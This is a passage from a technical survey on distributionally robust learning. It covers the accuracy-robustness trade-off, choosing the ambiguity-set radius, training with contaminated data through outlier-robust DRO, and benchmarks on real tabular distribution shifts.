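Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued that the two goals can conflict and, as Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues recount, constructed plausible settings in which the best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier rely on different features. The 101-feature example is one such setting, because its weak features are useful on the assumed model but not under the shift. Even unlimited data and computing power would not remove the conflict.

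Zhang and colleagues (2019) split robust error into the ordinary error and the share of cases that the classifier gets right but an adversary can push across the boundary. At a limit of 0.3, the ordinary classifier in the example has an ordinary error of 0.04% and a second part of 29.5%. For the robust classifier, the figures are 6.7% and 4.8%. They used this split to build a training method with a setting for the weight on the second part.

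The main reply is that images may not be like these examples. Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in standard image datasets and found them large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. The loss must then come from the training method or from too little data. Their result shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from the available images. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) had already shown for Gaussian classes that robust learning can require more data. Carmon and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues later found that larger training sets help, and Carmon and colleagues enlarged theirs with unlabelled images.

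The loss of accuracy is still substantial. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The limits are on the change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, except in the second row, where the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change.

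| Dataset and limit on the change | Models | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Loss against a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact architecture. Among exact matches only, the average accuracy loss is between 4 and 14 points. The ordinary results for ImageNet come from an older training recipe, and a newer one would probably increase the measured loss. Only two of the 186 models beat their matched ordinary model, each by 0.4 points.

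Some of the loss has nonetheless proved avoidable. The ten CIFAR-10 models that are most accurate under attack at 8/255 average 93.7% on unaltered images, six points above the average for all 98. If the average model were already at a limit where the data forced a strict trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the most robust models would be among the least accurate. The most robust model reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images is still 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model of any architecture. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 13 points below the best ordinary model.

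The Gaussian analyses support this. They predict a negligible loss when the classes are well separated and the limit is small, but Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues note that practical algorithms rarely come close to this. Either the limits in these benchmarks are too large for this prediction to apply, or the training methods are far from the best possible. Progress among the most robust models suggests that training explains a good part of the loss, but no one has yet trained an image classifier that shows how much would remain with the best possible training.

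## How large should the set be?

The learner has to choose the radius before solving the min-max problem. A radius that allows for sampling error should shrink towards zero as records accumulate, because the sample comes to resemble the population. A radius that allows for a change between training and deployment should not shrink, because more records from the old population carry no information about the new one.

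These radii can differ widely, as in the example of the clinic with one blood reading. For a small chi-square set of radius r, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the losses. The usual 95% upper confidence limit on the true risk, estimated from n records, is the mean loss plus 1.645/√n standard deviations. The two match when r = 2.7/n, which is 0.0027 for 1,000 records. Within that set, the share of patients with middle readings can rise from 30% to at most 32.4%. In the town where the clinic opened its branch, the share is 70%, and the chi-square divergence from the original population is 0.76, about 280 times the radius. With 100,000 records, the matching radius would be 100 times smaller.

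### Covering the true distribution

The most direct way to allow for sampling error is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. For a type-1 Wasserstein ball around n records with m features, Kuhn and colleagues give the required radius as a constant times n^(−1/m) for large n, if m is above 2 and extreme values are rare enough. With 1,000 records and 10 features, n^(−1/10) is about 0.50, whereas n^(−1/2) is about 0.03. Reducing n^(−1/10) to 0.03 would take 10¹⁵ records.

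The dimension matters because a sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. Cutting every side of a ten-dimensional cube in half gives 1,024 smaller cubes, so 1,000 records average about one per smaller cube. To turn the sample into a smooth distribution over the original cube, the adversary must spread each record's mass over a region half as wide as that cube.

A radius of 0.5 can make a classifier useless. Robust logistic regression with fixed labels adds ρ‖w‖ to the average loss, where ρ is the radius. Compared with zero weights, a weight vector of length s lowers the average loss by at most s/2 times the length of the average of yx, and it adds ρs to the penalty. If two equally common classes have means m and −m, the robust weights are therefore all zero whenever the length of m is at most 2ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and Gaussian classes of variance 1, this happens even when m has length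 1, where the ordinary classifier could be right 84% of the time.

The guarantee holds if the set contains the true distribution, but it can also hold if the set does not. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between the training data and the true distribution is the largest gap between a function's averages under the two, over all functions with a slope of at most 1. One such function is the distance from a point to the nearest training record, which is zero on every record and, in ten dimensions, large almost everywhere else. No linear classifier has a loss of this shape, so the radius does not need to account for this function if the learner uses only linear classifiers.

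A set that restricts only means and covariances also avoids the problem, because it has to cover only a fixed number of parameters. Kuhn and colleagues show that a margin proportional to 1/√n is enough. If the fitted model belongs to the wrong family, a ball around it still needs a radius that does not shrink as n grows, unless its centre is corrected with held-out data, as in diagnostic transport.

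### Why a smaller radius can be enough

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, dropped the requirement that the ball contain the true distribution. They only required it to contain a distribution with the same lowest-risk weights as the true one. The Wasserstein profile is the distance from the sample to the nearest such distribution, and they set the radius so that it exceeds this distance with 95% probability.

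Estimating an average shows why this distance is short. If the sample mean differs from the true mean, shifting every record by the difference makes the true mean the best estimate, even if the shifted data still differ from the true distribution in other ways. If each record has ten measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the mean of 1,000 records has length √(10/1000) = 0.1.

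The same reasoning works for a classifier. At β the gradient of the loss averages to zero over the population, but over n records its average differs from zero by an amount of order 1/√n. The adversary only has to move the data enough to cancel this error. For logistic regression, one can set the radius without cross-validation by drawing random Gaussian vectors with the second moments of the features, finding the length that 95% of them stay below, and dividing it by √n. The length is measured in the same norm as the adversary's distance.

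The table applies this method to independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The coverage column omits the constant, so only its pattern, not its values, can be compared with the other columns.

| Features | Records | Coverage rate, n^(−1/m) | Profile radius, Euclidean distance | Profile radius, largest coordinate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.014 | 0.0089 |
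| 100 | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.035 | 0.011 |

A hundred times more data cuts the profile radius by a factor of ten, regardless of the number of features. The recipe assumes that the true log-odds are linear in the features, which is awkward for a method meant to handle wrong models. The underlying theory is more general, but it describes the limit in which the number of records grows while the number of features stays fixed.

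Blanchet and colleagues tested the profile radius on regression, not classification. In a simulation with 300 features, of which three mattered, they compared it with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. With 350 records, the mean squared test error was 122.6 for the profile radius, 117.3 for cross-validation and 702.7 for unpenalised regression. With 3,500 records, the profile radius did better than cross-validation, at 108.4 against 113.8. On diabetes records from 142 patients, the two were close, at 0.60 and 0.57. The profile radius needs only one fit, which saves a lot of computation on large problems.

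Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved a guarantee that holds for finite samples. Under certain conditions, a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, is large enough that with high probability every classifier under consideration has a true risk below its worst-case risk plus a remainder of order 1/n. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had already proved a similar rate for linear classifiers, and Gao extended it to much more general losses.

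The sampling error of the average loss and the risk added by the ball both grow with the steepness of the loss. Take a linear classifier with the logistic loss and weights of length 2, and suppose the classes have opposite means and independent features with variance 1. Its margins have a standard deviation of 2, and its losses vary no more than that, so the average loss over 1,000 records has a standard error of at most 2/√1000 = 0.063. A ball of radius ρ adds 2ρ to the risk, so a radius of 0.063 allows for two standard errors. With weights of length 20, the sampling error and the added risk are both ten times as large, so the same radius works. Allowing for every classifier at once needs a larger constant, and Gao shows that this constant depends only mildly on the dimension in a range of applications.

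A ball this small almost certainly excludes the true distribution when there are many features. The guarantee still holds because it concerns the risks of the available classifiers and does not require the ball to contain the true distribution. But it assumes that the records and the future cases come from the same population. For example, a clinic with ten features and a million records would get a Euclidean profile radius of about 0.004, but a recalibration that lowered every reading by 0.3 would move the data by 0.95.

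### A radius for a real change

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived a bound for a classifier that the learner trains on one distribution and uses on another. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions, and let L be the steepest rate at which any available classifier's loss changes as a data point moves. The bound is on the excess risk, meaning the robust classifier's risk in deployment minus the lowest risk any available classifier could have there:

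excess risk ≤ L × max(D − ρ, 0) + penalty(ρ) + (J_train − J_deploy) + sampling error

The term L × max(D − ρ, 0) covers the part of the shift outside the ball and falls to zero once the ball reaches the deployment distribution. The penalty is how much an adversary with radius ρ could raise the risk of the classifier that is best for the training distribution, so it rises with ρ. J_train and J_deploy are the lowest possible risks on the two distributions, which the learner cannot affect. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, regardless of the number of features.

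The penalty is about ρ when L is 2, D is 0.1, and the best classifier for the training distribution has a loss with slope 1.

| Radius | Part of the shift outside the ball, times L | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The sum is smallest when the set's radius equals the true distance. A radius of twice that distance gives the same sum as no protection, and a larger radius is worse. More training data reduces the sampling error but does not change the best radius.

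This is an upper limit on the excess risk, so a lower value does not prove the classifier does better. If the best classifier for the training distribution is already as steep as any available one, the penalty grows as fast as the other term falls, and no radius improves on ERM. Li and colleagues give a one-parameter example where this happens and every radius below 1 leaves the decision unchanged. The theorem also requires bounded data and a loss of limited slope, which excludes the zero-one loss.

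### Fixing an acceptable loss instead

Many users would find it easier to name a loss they can live with than a Wasserstein distance. Robust satisficing, a method by Long, Sim and Zhou, starts from such a figure. The user sets an acceptable loss τ, and the learner finds the classifier with the smallest number k such that, for every distribution Q,

R(Q, g) ≤ τ + k × (Wasserstein distance from Q to the sample)

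Here k is the classifier's fragility. There is no ball, so the bound holds at every distance from the sample. With τ = 0.32 and k = 1.5, a shift of distance 0.1 can raise the risk to at most 0.47, and a shift of 0.2 to at most 0.62. The sample is at distance zero from itself, so τ cannot be lower than the smallest average training loss.

For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, fixed labels and unrestricted inputs, the smallest k that works is the dual norm of the weights. Robust satisficing therefore picks the weight vector with the smallest dual norm among those whose average training loss is at most τ. DRO instead adds a penalty on the same norm to the training loss. For each acceptable loss τ, some radius gives the same classifier, so the methods differ only in whether the user supplies τ or the radius.

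An older approach, which Gotoh and colleagues describe, similarly reverses the problem but keeps the ball. The user sets a target for the worst-case result, and the learner chooses the largest radius at which some decision still meets it.

Li and colleagues derive a corresponding bound for robust satisficing, in which the shift contributes kD and the penalty is the extra training loss the user accepted. DRO reduces the distance that counts toward the bound, while robust satisficing reduces the risk added per unit of distance. Accepting a higher training loss lowers k, which is never above L.

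### Knowing only the size or only the direction of the shift

Li and colleagues used these bounds to compare the methods when the user has the same partial information for both.

If the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, they can set the DRO radius to that size. For robust satisficing, they can set τ to the worst-case risk of the ERM classifier over the same ball. The two methods then have equal penalties, apart from sampling error. DRO has the tighter bound, because the ball already contains the deployment distribution and the shift adds nothing more, whereas it still adds kD to the robust satisficing bound.

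If the user knows the direction of the shift, for instance that demand will rise, only its size has to be guessed. The radius is then the distance to the guessed distribution, and τ is the ERM classifier's risk under that distribution. Robust satisficing now has the lower penalty, because DRO guards against the worst direction in the ball even though the user knows the real one. Robust satisficing also has the smaller overall bound if the guess is much too small, meaning that the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true distance. For example, if the fragility k is half of L, the guess must be at most half the true distance. If the guess is right or too large, the ball covers the shift and the bounds do not show which method is better.

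The simulations all involve inventory problems rather than classifiers. In one, a seller stocks two products, and running out of the second costs more. Li and colleagues limited the DRO adversary to Gaussian demand with a shifted mean, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have given the same stock levels as ERM. When the size of the shift was known and its direction was drawn at random 500 times, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO's advantage over ERM grew with the size of the shift, though not in every direction.

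With a known direction, the results depended on which product's demand rose, because both robust methods tend to stock more of the second product. Both beat ERM when demand rose mainly for that product and the guess was much too small, and robust satisficing could then beat DRO. When demand rose mainly for the first product, the extra stock was of the wrong product, and large guesses made both methods worse than ERM.

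The other simulation had ten stores and a known rise in demand. Robust satisficing had lower costs than DRO when the guess was far too small. When the guess was too large and early orders were cheap, DRO overstocked and did much worse than both robust satisficing and ERM. When early orders were expensive, DRO could do better than robust satisficing. These patterns mostly fit the theory, but many of them result from the unequal costs of overstocking and understocking, and a classification problem may not have a similar imbalance.

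### What practitioners do

Most users choose the radius by cross-validation on the training data. In a typical version for a decision problem, the algorithm in *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) fits a random forest to the training set, solves the robust problem for each candidate size, and keeps the size that scores best on a separate validation set.

Choosing the radius by validation score is a sensible way to deal with sampling error, but it tends to give too small a radius for a shift. The validation records come from the same population as the training records, so the score measures only how well a radius works on that population. In the earlier example with 101 features, a radius of 0 would score better than 0.25 on a large validation set from the assumed model, although 0.25 is far more accurate under the 0.3 shift.

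Gotoh and colleagues found the same problem in a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of data. Choosing the setting by average utility on resampled data gave no protection. A moderate amount of protection would have cut the variance of the result by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. Fixing a confidence level of 90%, 95% or 99% without considering the particular portfolio was no better, because it gave very conservative portfolios.

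The user can also choose the set's size from a curve. This involves drawing many resamples of the data, fitting the robust model to each one at every candidate size, and plotting the mean result against its variance. A little protection barely worsens the mean, so the curve usually starts with a steep fall in variance, and the user can stop enlarging the set before the mean deteriorates much. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) draws such a curve from cross-validation for a stocking problem and marks three possible choices: the lowest mean cost, the lowest variance, and the lowest average of the mean and the standard deviation.

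The curve allows a better-informed choice than the mean alone, but neither shows how the classifier will perform on a new kind of patient. The variance of the loss measures only sensitivity to small changes in the proportions of cases the learner has already seen.

Validation data from a different population are more useful. A learner with dated records can train on the earlier ones and choose the radius by the loss on the later ones, and a hospital group can hold out a whole site. Choosing settings by accuracy on a rare group, which helped so much on Waterbirds and CelebA, works on the same principle. A radius chosen this way suits the kinds of shift that have already happened, but no split of the online retailer's older records would have contained anything like its "buy one, get two free" promotion.

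Setting the radius to the measured Wasserstein distance between two past periods overstates the shift when there are many features, because even two samples of 1,000 records from the same population are far apart. The learner can check for this by splitting one period at random and measuring the distance between the halves. The distance between the two periods' average feature vectors is easier to estimate, but the true Wasserstein distance can be larger.

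Instead of choosing one radius, a user can also ask how large a shift the classifier could withstand. If a linear classifier has an average logistic loss of 0.30 and weights of length 2, its worst-case risk at radius ρ is 0.30 + 2ρ. This reaches 0.69, the loss of a classifier that only guesses, when ρ is about 0.2. A doctor or a marketing manager may be able to judge whether a shift of that size is plausible, especially if the features have familiar units.

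### What the training data cannot reveal

Li and colleagues point out that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample. For example, the clinic's past records are equally probable whether or not the new strain arrives, so no method can use them to tell whether it will.

To guarantee a risk below the 24% it gets from tossing a coin, the clinic needs outside information, such as a report that the strain has reached a neighbouring region. Neither a million more records nor a better tuning method would make that guarantee possible.

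## What if the training data themselves are contaminated?

The ambiguity sets discussed so far mostly assume the training records are correct and protect against later changes in the data. If some records are wrong, because someone swapped a label or an instrument failed, training for the worst case can produce a worse classifier than ordinary training.

### How one wrong record can move the boundary

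Suppose a clinic flags patients whose blood reading, measured from a reference level, exceeds a threshold t. The classifier's score is the reading minus t. The training data are ten ill patients with readings of 2 and ten healthy patients with readings of −2, so both ERM with the logistic loss and robust training set t at 0. Now suppose the data also include an ill patient with a reading of 6 whom the laboratory recorded as healthy.

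ERM moves the threshold to 0.47, which still puts the other 20 patients on the correct side. A robust learner with a KL set and λ = 1 minimises the average of exp(ℓ), and its best threshold is

t = ½ log((10e⁻² + e⁶) / (10e⁻²)) = 2.85

The robust classifier now misses all ten ill patients with readings of 2. The wrong record makes up 5% of the sample, but the adversary gives it 36% of the weight. The KL radius that matches λ = 1 here is only 0.57.

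The cause is the steeper loss that Hu and colleagues identified. At a threshold of 0, its slope on the wrong record is about 403, compared with about 1 for the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification because it makes the classifier sensitive to outliers.

Capping the weights limits the damage from contaminated records but does not prevent it. CVaR with α = 0.1 trains only on the tenth of records with the highest losses. If 5% of the labels are wrong and those records have the highest losses, they make up half of the data it trains on.

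Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, looked for this effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the 5,049 training records, CVaR and chi-square training were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then removed the 200 records that an ERM model fitted worst, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 records were gone. Both robust methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, while the robust methods got much worse.

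The second step is stronger evidence because the flipped labels are certainly wrong. The first step may also have removed correct records of unusual people, which would make the task easier for any method.

### Errors before the choice and errors after it

Contamination happens before the learner chooses, which is why its remedy is optimistic. As Blanchet and colleagues point out, the sample still carries information about the clean population, so the learner can try to undo the damage. This leads to a min-min problem instead of a min-max one:

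min_g min_{Q ∈ C} R(Q, g)

Here C is a set of distributions that the clean data might plausibly have had. The learner picks the one that fits best.

The two approaches can give very different estimates of a typical value, as with the five readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. With squared distance as the loss, the ordinary estimate is the mean, 22. If an adversary may put all the weight on any reading, the best estimate is the midpoint of the extremes, 50.5. An optimist who may delete one reading deletes the 100 and gets 2.5, the mean of the other four. Statisticians call this trimming. The median, 3, also ignores the size of the extreme reading. If the last reading were 1,000, the mean would rise to 202 and the midpoint to 500.5, but the trimmed mean and the median would not change.

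Blanchet and colleagues recount a result from Jiang and Xie that the median solves a min-min problem. The learner chooses an estimate and a positive weight wᵢ for each of the n readings, subject to Σ 1/wᵢ = n², to minimise Σ wᵢdᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance from the reading to the estimate. For any given estimate, the best weights are proportional to 1/dᵢ and the minimum is the square of the average distance, so the median is optimal because it has the smallest average distance. These weights shrink as the distance grows, whereas a DRO adversary's weights rise with the loss.

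The standard description of bad data is Huber's contamination model from 1964:

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εH

Suppose the training data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the clean distribution, H is any distribution, and ε is the share of bad data. If P is Gaussian, ε is 10%, and all the bad values are very large, the median of the mixture is the point t where 0.9Φ(t) = 0.5, which is 0.14 standard deviations above the true centre. More data will not remove this bias, and making the bad values larger will not increase it. But a single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far.

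With 100 features, taking the median of each one separately can make the estimate wrong by 0.14 in every feature, which puts it a total distance of 1.4 from the true value. Blanchet and colleagues describe newer algorithms that repeatedly remove suspicious records and whose error doesn't grow with the number of features. These algorithms require assumptions about the clean data, such as a limit on its spread.

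### Filtering before reweighting

A learner may face wrong records and a shift at the same time. DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) combines the optimistic and pessimistic steps. In each training batch, it discards the share ε of examples with the highest losses, then applies CVaR or chi-square reweighting to the rest. In the threshold example, discarding one record out of 21 removes the wrong one and returns the threshold to 0.

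Zhai and colleagues assume Huber's model, in which a share ε of the training data is bad, with ε below one half. The user has to guess ε and should not guess below the true share. If the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk of the classifier with the lowest filtered risk exceeds the best possible for the clean distribution by at most order ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for the chi-square set. No method can improve on these rates. Cutting the share of bad data by a factor of 16 therefore divides the CVaR bound by eight but the chi-square bound only by two.

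A second theorem bounds the risk in the worst group, without knowing the groups, by the larger of three times the filtered risk and

3(σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε))

where α is the smallest group's share and σ² bounds the average squared loss. With α = 0.2, ε = 1% and σ = 0.5, this is 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 of a classifier that only guesses. The proofs also concern the exact minimiser, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to find for a neural network.

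They compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with filter | Chi-square | Chi-square with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

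Filtering raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but on COMPAS the filtered methods beat ERM by less than half a point, and on CivilComments the gains over the unfiltered methods were within the margin of error. Filtering also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points, though ERM's was only 0.7.

These accuracies depend on group labels in the validation set, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the settings and the stopping point. They also tried selection rules that don't use group labels, but none was satisfactory.

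*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a method that does not optimise directly for the worst case. The paper includes the filter because ambiguity aversion still tends to overemphasise outliers.

### Wasserstein sets and bad records

*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) argues that an ordinary Wasserstein ball can handle outliers, because a ball of the right radius contains the clean distribution and excludes the outlying one. Suppose 5% of the data come from a distribution at a type-1 Wasserstein distance of 10 from the clean one. The mixture is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from the clean distribution and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from the outlying one, so a ball centred on the mixture with any radius between these values contains the clean distribution but not the outlying one.

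The guarantee then covers the clean population, but the ball also contains a mixture with 10% outliers, 0.5 away in the other direction, so training must also protect against it. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss and fixed labels, robust training still minimizes the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the weights, so a wrong record keeps its full influence on the average.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, modify the Wasserstein distance to let a share ε of the mass change arbitrarily before measuring how far the rest must move. The ball around the contaminated sample then contains the clean distribution even if that share of the records is worthless.

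This alone would let the adversary put a share ε of the mass infinitely far away. Nietert and colleagues therefore also limit the spread of the distributions in the set. They find a rough centre z₀ by trimming each coordinate, then penalize the adversary for a point's squared distance from z₀ as well as its distance from the record, so using a record far from the centre incurs a large penalty.

They assume that ε is at most 49% and that the clean data have bounded covariance. If the best classifier's loss has slope at most L, its features number d, and the clean data are within a Wasserstein distance ρ apart from the bad share, the excess risk on the clean distribution is at most a constant times

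L(ρ + √(dε))

No method can do better in general. If the loss depends on only k directions in the data, √(kε) replaces √(dε). With 100 features, 5% bad data and k = 1, this lowers the value from 2.24 to 0.22. To reach these bounds, the user must know, at least roughly, ρ and either ε or the spread of the clean data.

In their main experiment, a regression with nine features, Nietert and colleagues corrupted 10% of the records and multiplied their features by eight. The method had a low excess risk as long as the assumed share of bad data was at least the true share. This test favours the method, because they chose a corruption that can make ordinary Wasserstein training arbitrarily bad. They report that the method also did better than ordinary Wasserstein training on simple classification tasks with contaminated data.

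Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that as the Wasserstein radius shrinks to zero, this approach becomes a variant of CVaR that discards the wrong records, those with the lowest losses. For example, if the losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.3 and one quarter of the records are assumed to be contaminated, CVaR drops the 0.1 and averages the rest to get 0.97, while trimming drops the 2.3 and gets 0.23. In their view, such an ambiguity set best describes outliers that appear after deployment.

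The guarantee still holds when the training data are contaminated, because the ambiguity set contains the clean distribution. But the learner must also guard against distributions in which the bad records are genuine.

### When nothing is known about the clean data

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, accept that pessimism and make no assumption about the shape of the clean distribution. Their set, named after the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, contains every distribution the adversary can reach by moving each record at most a small distance and moving a share α of them anywhere. In the worst case, the adversary gives the largest possible loss to the α share of records that had the lowest losses. If the largest possible loss is 5, the four losses above become 0.2, 0.4, 2.3 and 5, and the average rises from 0.75 to 1.98.

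If less than a share α of the data is wrong and the noise in the rest stays within its limit, the worst-case risk over the ambiguity set is at least as high as the true risk for every classifier. Any other estimate with this guarantee must be at least as high. Adding a KL constraint of radius r accounts for sampling error, and the probability that the guarantee fails then shrinks like e^(−rn) as the number of records n grows.

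In linear classification with the hinge loss, the method gives nearly the same classifier as a standard support vector machine. The paper tests the method on real data in a portfolio problem. In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) applied it to neural networks under attacks that alter both the training data and the inputs after training. They report state-of-the-art performance with little extra computation.

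### Handling the two errors separately

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas model contamination separately from the ambiguity set. They assume that an adversary sees the clean sample and replaces a fraction ε < 1/2 of its examples, including their labels, with arbitrary ones. The clean inputs must have bounded covariance, and the loss must be convex with bounded slope, like the logistic and hinge losses.

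For a linear classifier, the type-1 Wasserstein set then only adds its usual penalty on the weights. The algorithm must still estimate the average loss gradient from contaminated records, so at each step it replaces the plain average with a robust estimate of the mean. This prevents a small group of records from controlling the training.

They prove that the worst-case risk around the clean distribution exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times σL‖w‖√ε, where σ measures the spread of the inputs, L is the slope of the loss, w is the best weight vector and ε is the fraction of bad data. The number of features affects how many records the method needs but not this bound. A Wasserstein radius of ρ adds ρL‖w‖ to the risk, so 1% of bad data adds about as much risk as a radius of 0.1σ, up to the constant.

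The method reduces to ordinary distributionally robust optimization (DRO) when none of the training data are contaminated, and to ordinary robust estimation when the ambiguity set's radius is zero. It is the first to combine the two with both a proof and an efficient algorithm, but it does not cover neural networks.

### A rare group or a cluster of errors

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 records, of which 30 have very high readings. Ten of the 30 are labeled ill and 20 healthy. Perhaps a common medicine raises the reading in healthy people, in which case the records are right and the clinic should not flag such readings. Or perhaps the 20 healthy records are laboratory errors and everyone whose reading is really this high is ill, in which case the clinic should flag every such reading. If up to 2% of the data may be bad, both explanations fit the records equally well. A million more records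 from the same source would not help the clinic choose between them, because they would show the same two-to-one ratio.

Any method's assumptions must therefore favour one explanation. Filtering out the 2% of records with the highest losses works if they are laboratory errors, but it can remove the patients who take the medicine. Giving high losses more weight protects those patients, but it also amplifies errors. Bennouna and Van Parys make the same point about their own ambiguity set. Identifying outliers is sound only under structural assumptions about the clean distribution, such as normality or bounded variance.

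Those assumptions can exclude real patients. A group that makes up 2% of patients and lies ten standard deviations from the rest adds about 2 to the variance in that direction. A method that limits the variance to 1 would treat some of this group as contamination.

The overlap also appears in real datasets. On CelebA, with α fixed at 0.2, Zhai and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy by discarding 0.5% of the examples, which they suspect is close to the true share of errors. The smallest group in their test makes up about 0.8% of the data. On Waterbirds, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so a filter set at 1.2% could discard all of them.

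Information from outside the sample can settle the matter. The clinic could retest the 20 patients, or ask which of them take the medicine.

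## Does the protection hold up when real data change?

Many tests of DRO draw the training and test data from the same source, or simulate the kind of shift that the method's ambiguity set covers. The largest tests on populations that really differ use tabular data, such as census responses. In these tests, robust training has usually done no better than ordinary training of a good model, and its gains have come mainly where the ambiguity set described the actual change.

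### Which changes occur in practice

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a test bed built from natural shifts in five tabular datasets. The November 2024 revision compares 60,000 configurations of DRO and of methods for unbalanced data. Y|X shifts were the most common, although most machine learning research on shifts is about covariate shifts. The robust methods' performance varied widely with the type of shift and was no better than that of ordinary methods.

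An earlier version of the study, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, describes the design in detail, with different counts. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained 22 methods on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. They separated the two kinds of shift with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023).

One can compare how labels depend on an input only where both populations contain such inputs. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution of inputs, with density proportional to

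p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the input densities in training and deployment. It then goes from one population to the other in three steps. The first replaces the training inputs with the shared ones, the second switches to the new relationship between inputs and labels, and the third replaces the shared inputs with the deployment ones. Any loss of accuracy in the second step comes from the Y|X shift, and the rest comes from covariate shift.

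Suppose the clinic with one blood reading opens its branch in the new town just as the new strain arrives there. The share of patients with low, middle and high readings changes from 50%, 30% and 20% to 20%, 70% and 10%, and the share of ill patients in the middle group rises from 40% to 60%. The risk of the old rule, which flags only high readings, rises from 21% to 46%. On the shared distribution, which has 34% low, 50% middle and 16% high readings, the old rule's risk is 26.6% with the old illness rates and 36.6% with the new ones. The Y|X shift therefore accounts for 10 points of the 25-point rise in risk, and covariate shift for the other 15.

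With many features, nobody can read the densities from a table, so the researchers train a classifier to tell the two populations apart and use its probabilities to reweight the records.

The table shows how much accuracy a tuned XGBoost model lost in seven settings. The last column covers all 22 methods and measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a configuration's accuracy on the training population predicts its accuracy on the new population.

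| Prediction | Trained on | Used on | Points lost | Share of loss from the Y–X relationship | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house within a year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
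| Severe road accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the mix of ages, because covariate shift was prominent in their natural data only in the change over time. Across 169 pairs of populations with a loss above 8 points, Y|X shifts were the main cause in 80% or 87% (the paper gives both figures). When Y|X shifts dominated, a model's accuracy on the old population poorly predicted its accuracy on the new one.

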